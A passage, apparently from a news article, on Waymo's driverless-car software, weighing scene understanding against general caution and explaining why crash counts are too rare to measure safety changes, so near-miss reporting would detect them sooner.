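A Waymo representative told ABC15 that the software "can solve more ambiguous scenarios independently and needs less help", which would reduce both waiting and mistakes. Many of Waymo's worst incidents were failures to understand the scene. A car that recognises a flooded road, a school bus or an officer's hand signal can stop or proceed as appropriate. Making it more cautious in general would do little to prevent the school bus incidents and would leave more cars stalled.

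The real trade-off between caution and usefulness is in smaller decisions, such as how soon to pull away behind a pedestrian or how small a gap to accept. Crashes are too rare to be a good measure of it. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a trial of bolder software would need about 640 million miles in each of two groups of cars to reliably detect a 20 per cent increase in those crashes. That is more than twice the distance the whole fleet had driven by June 2026. Near misses and hard braking are far more common, so counting them could reveal a change much sooner. An Arizona bill would have required companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed.
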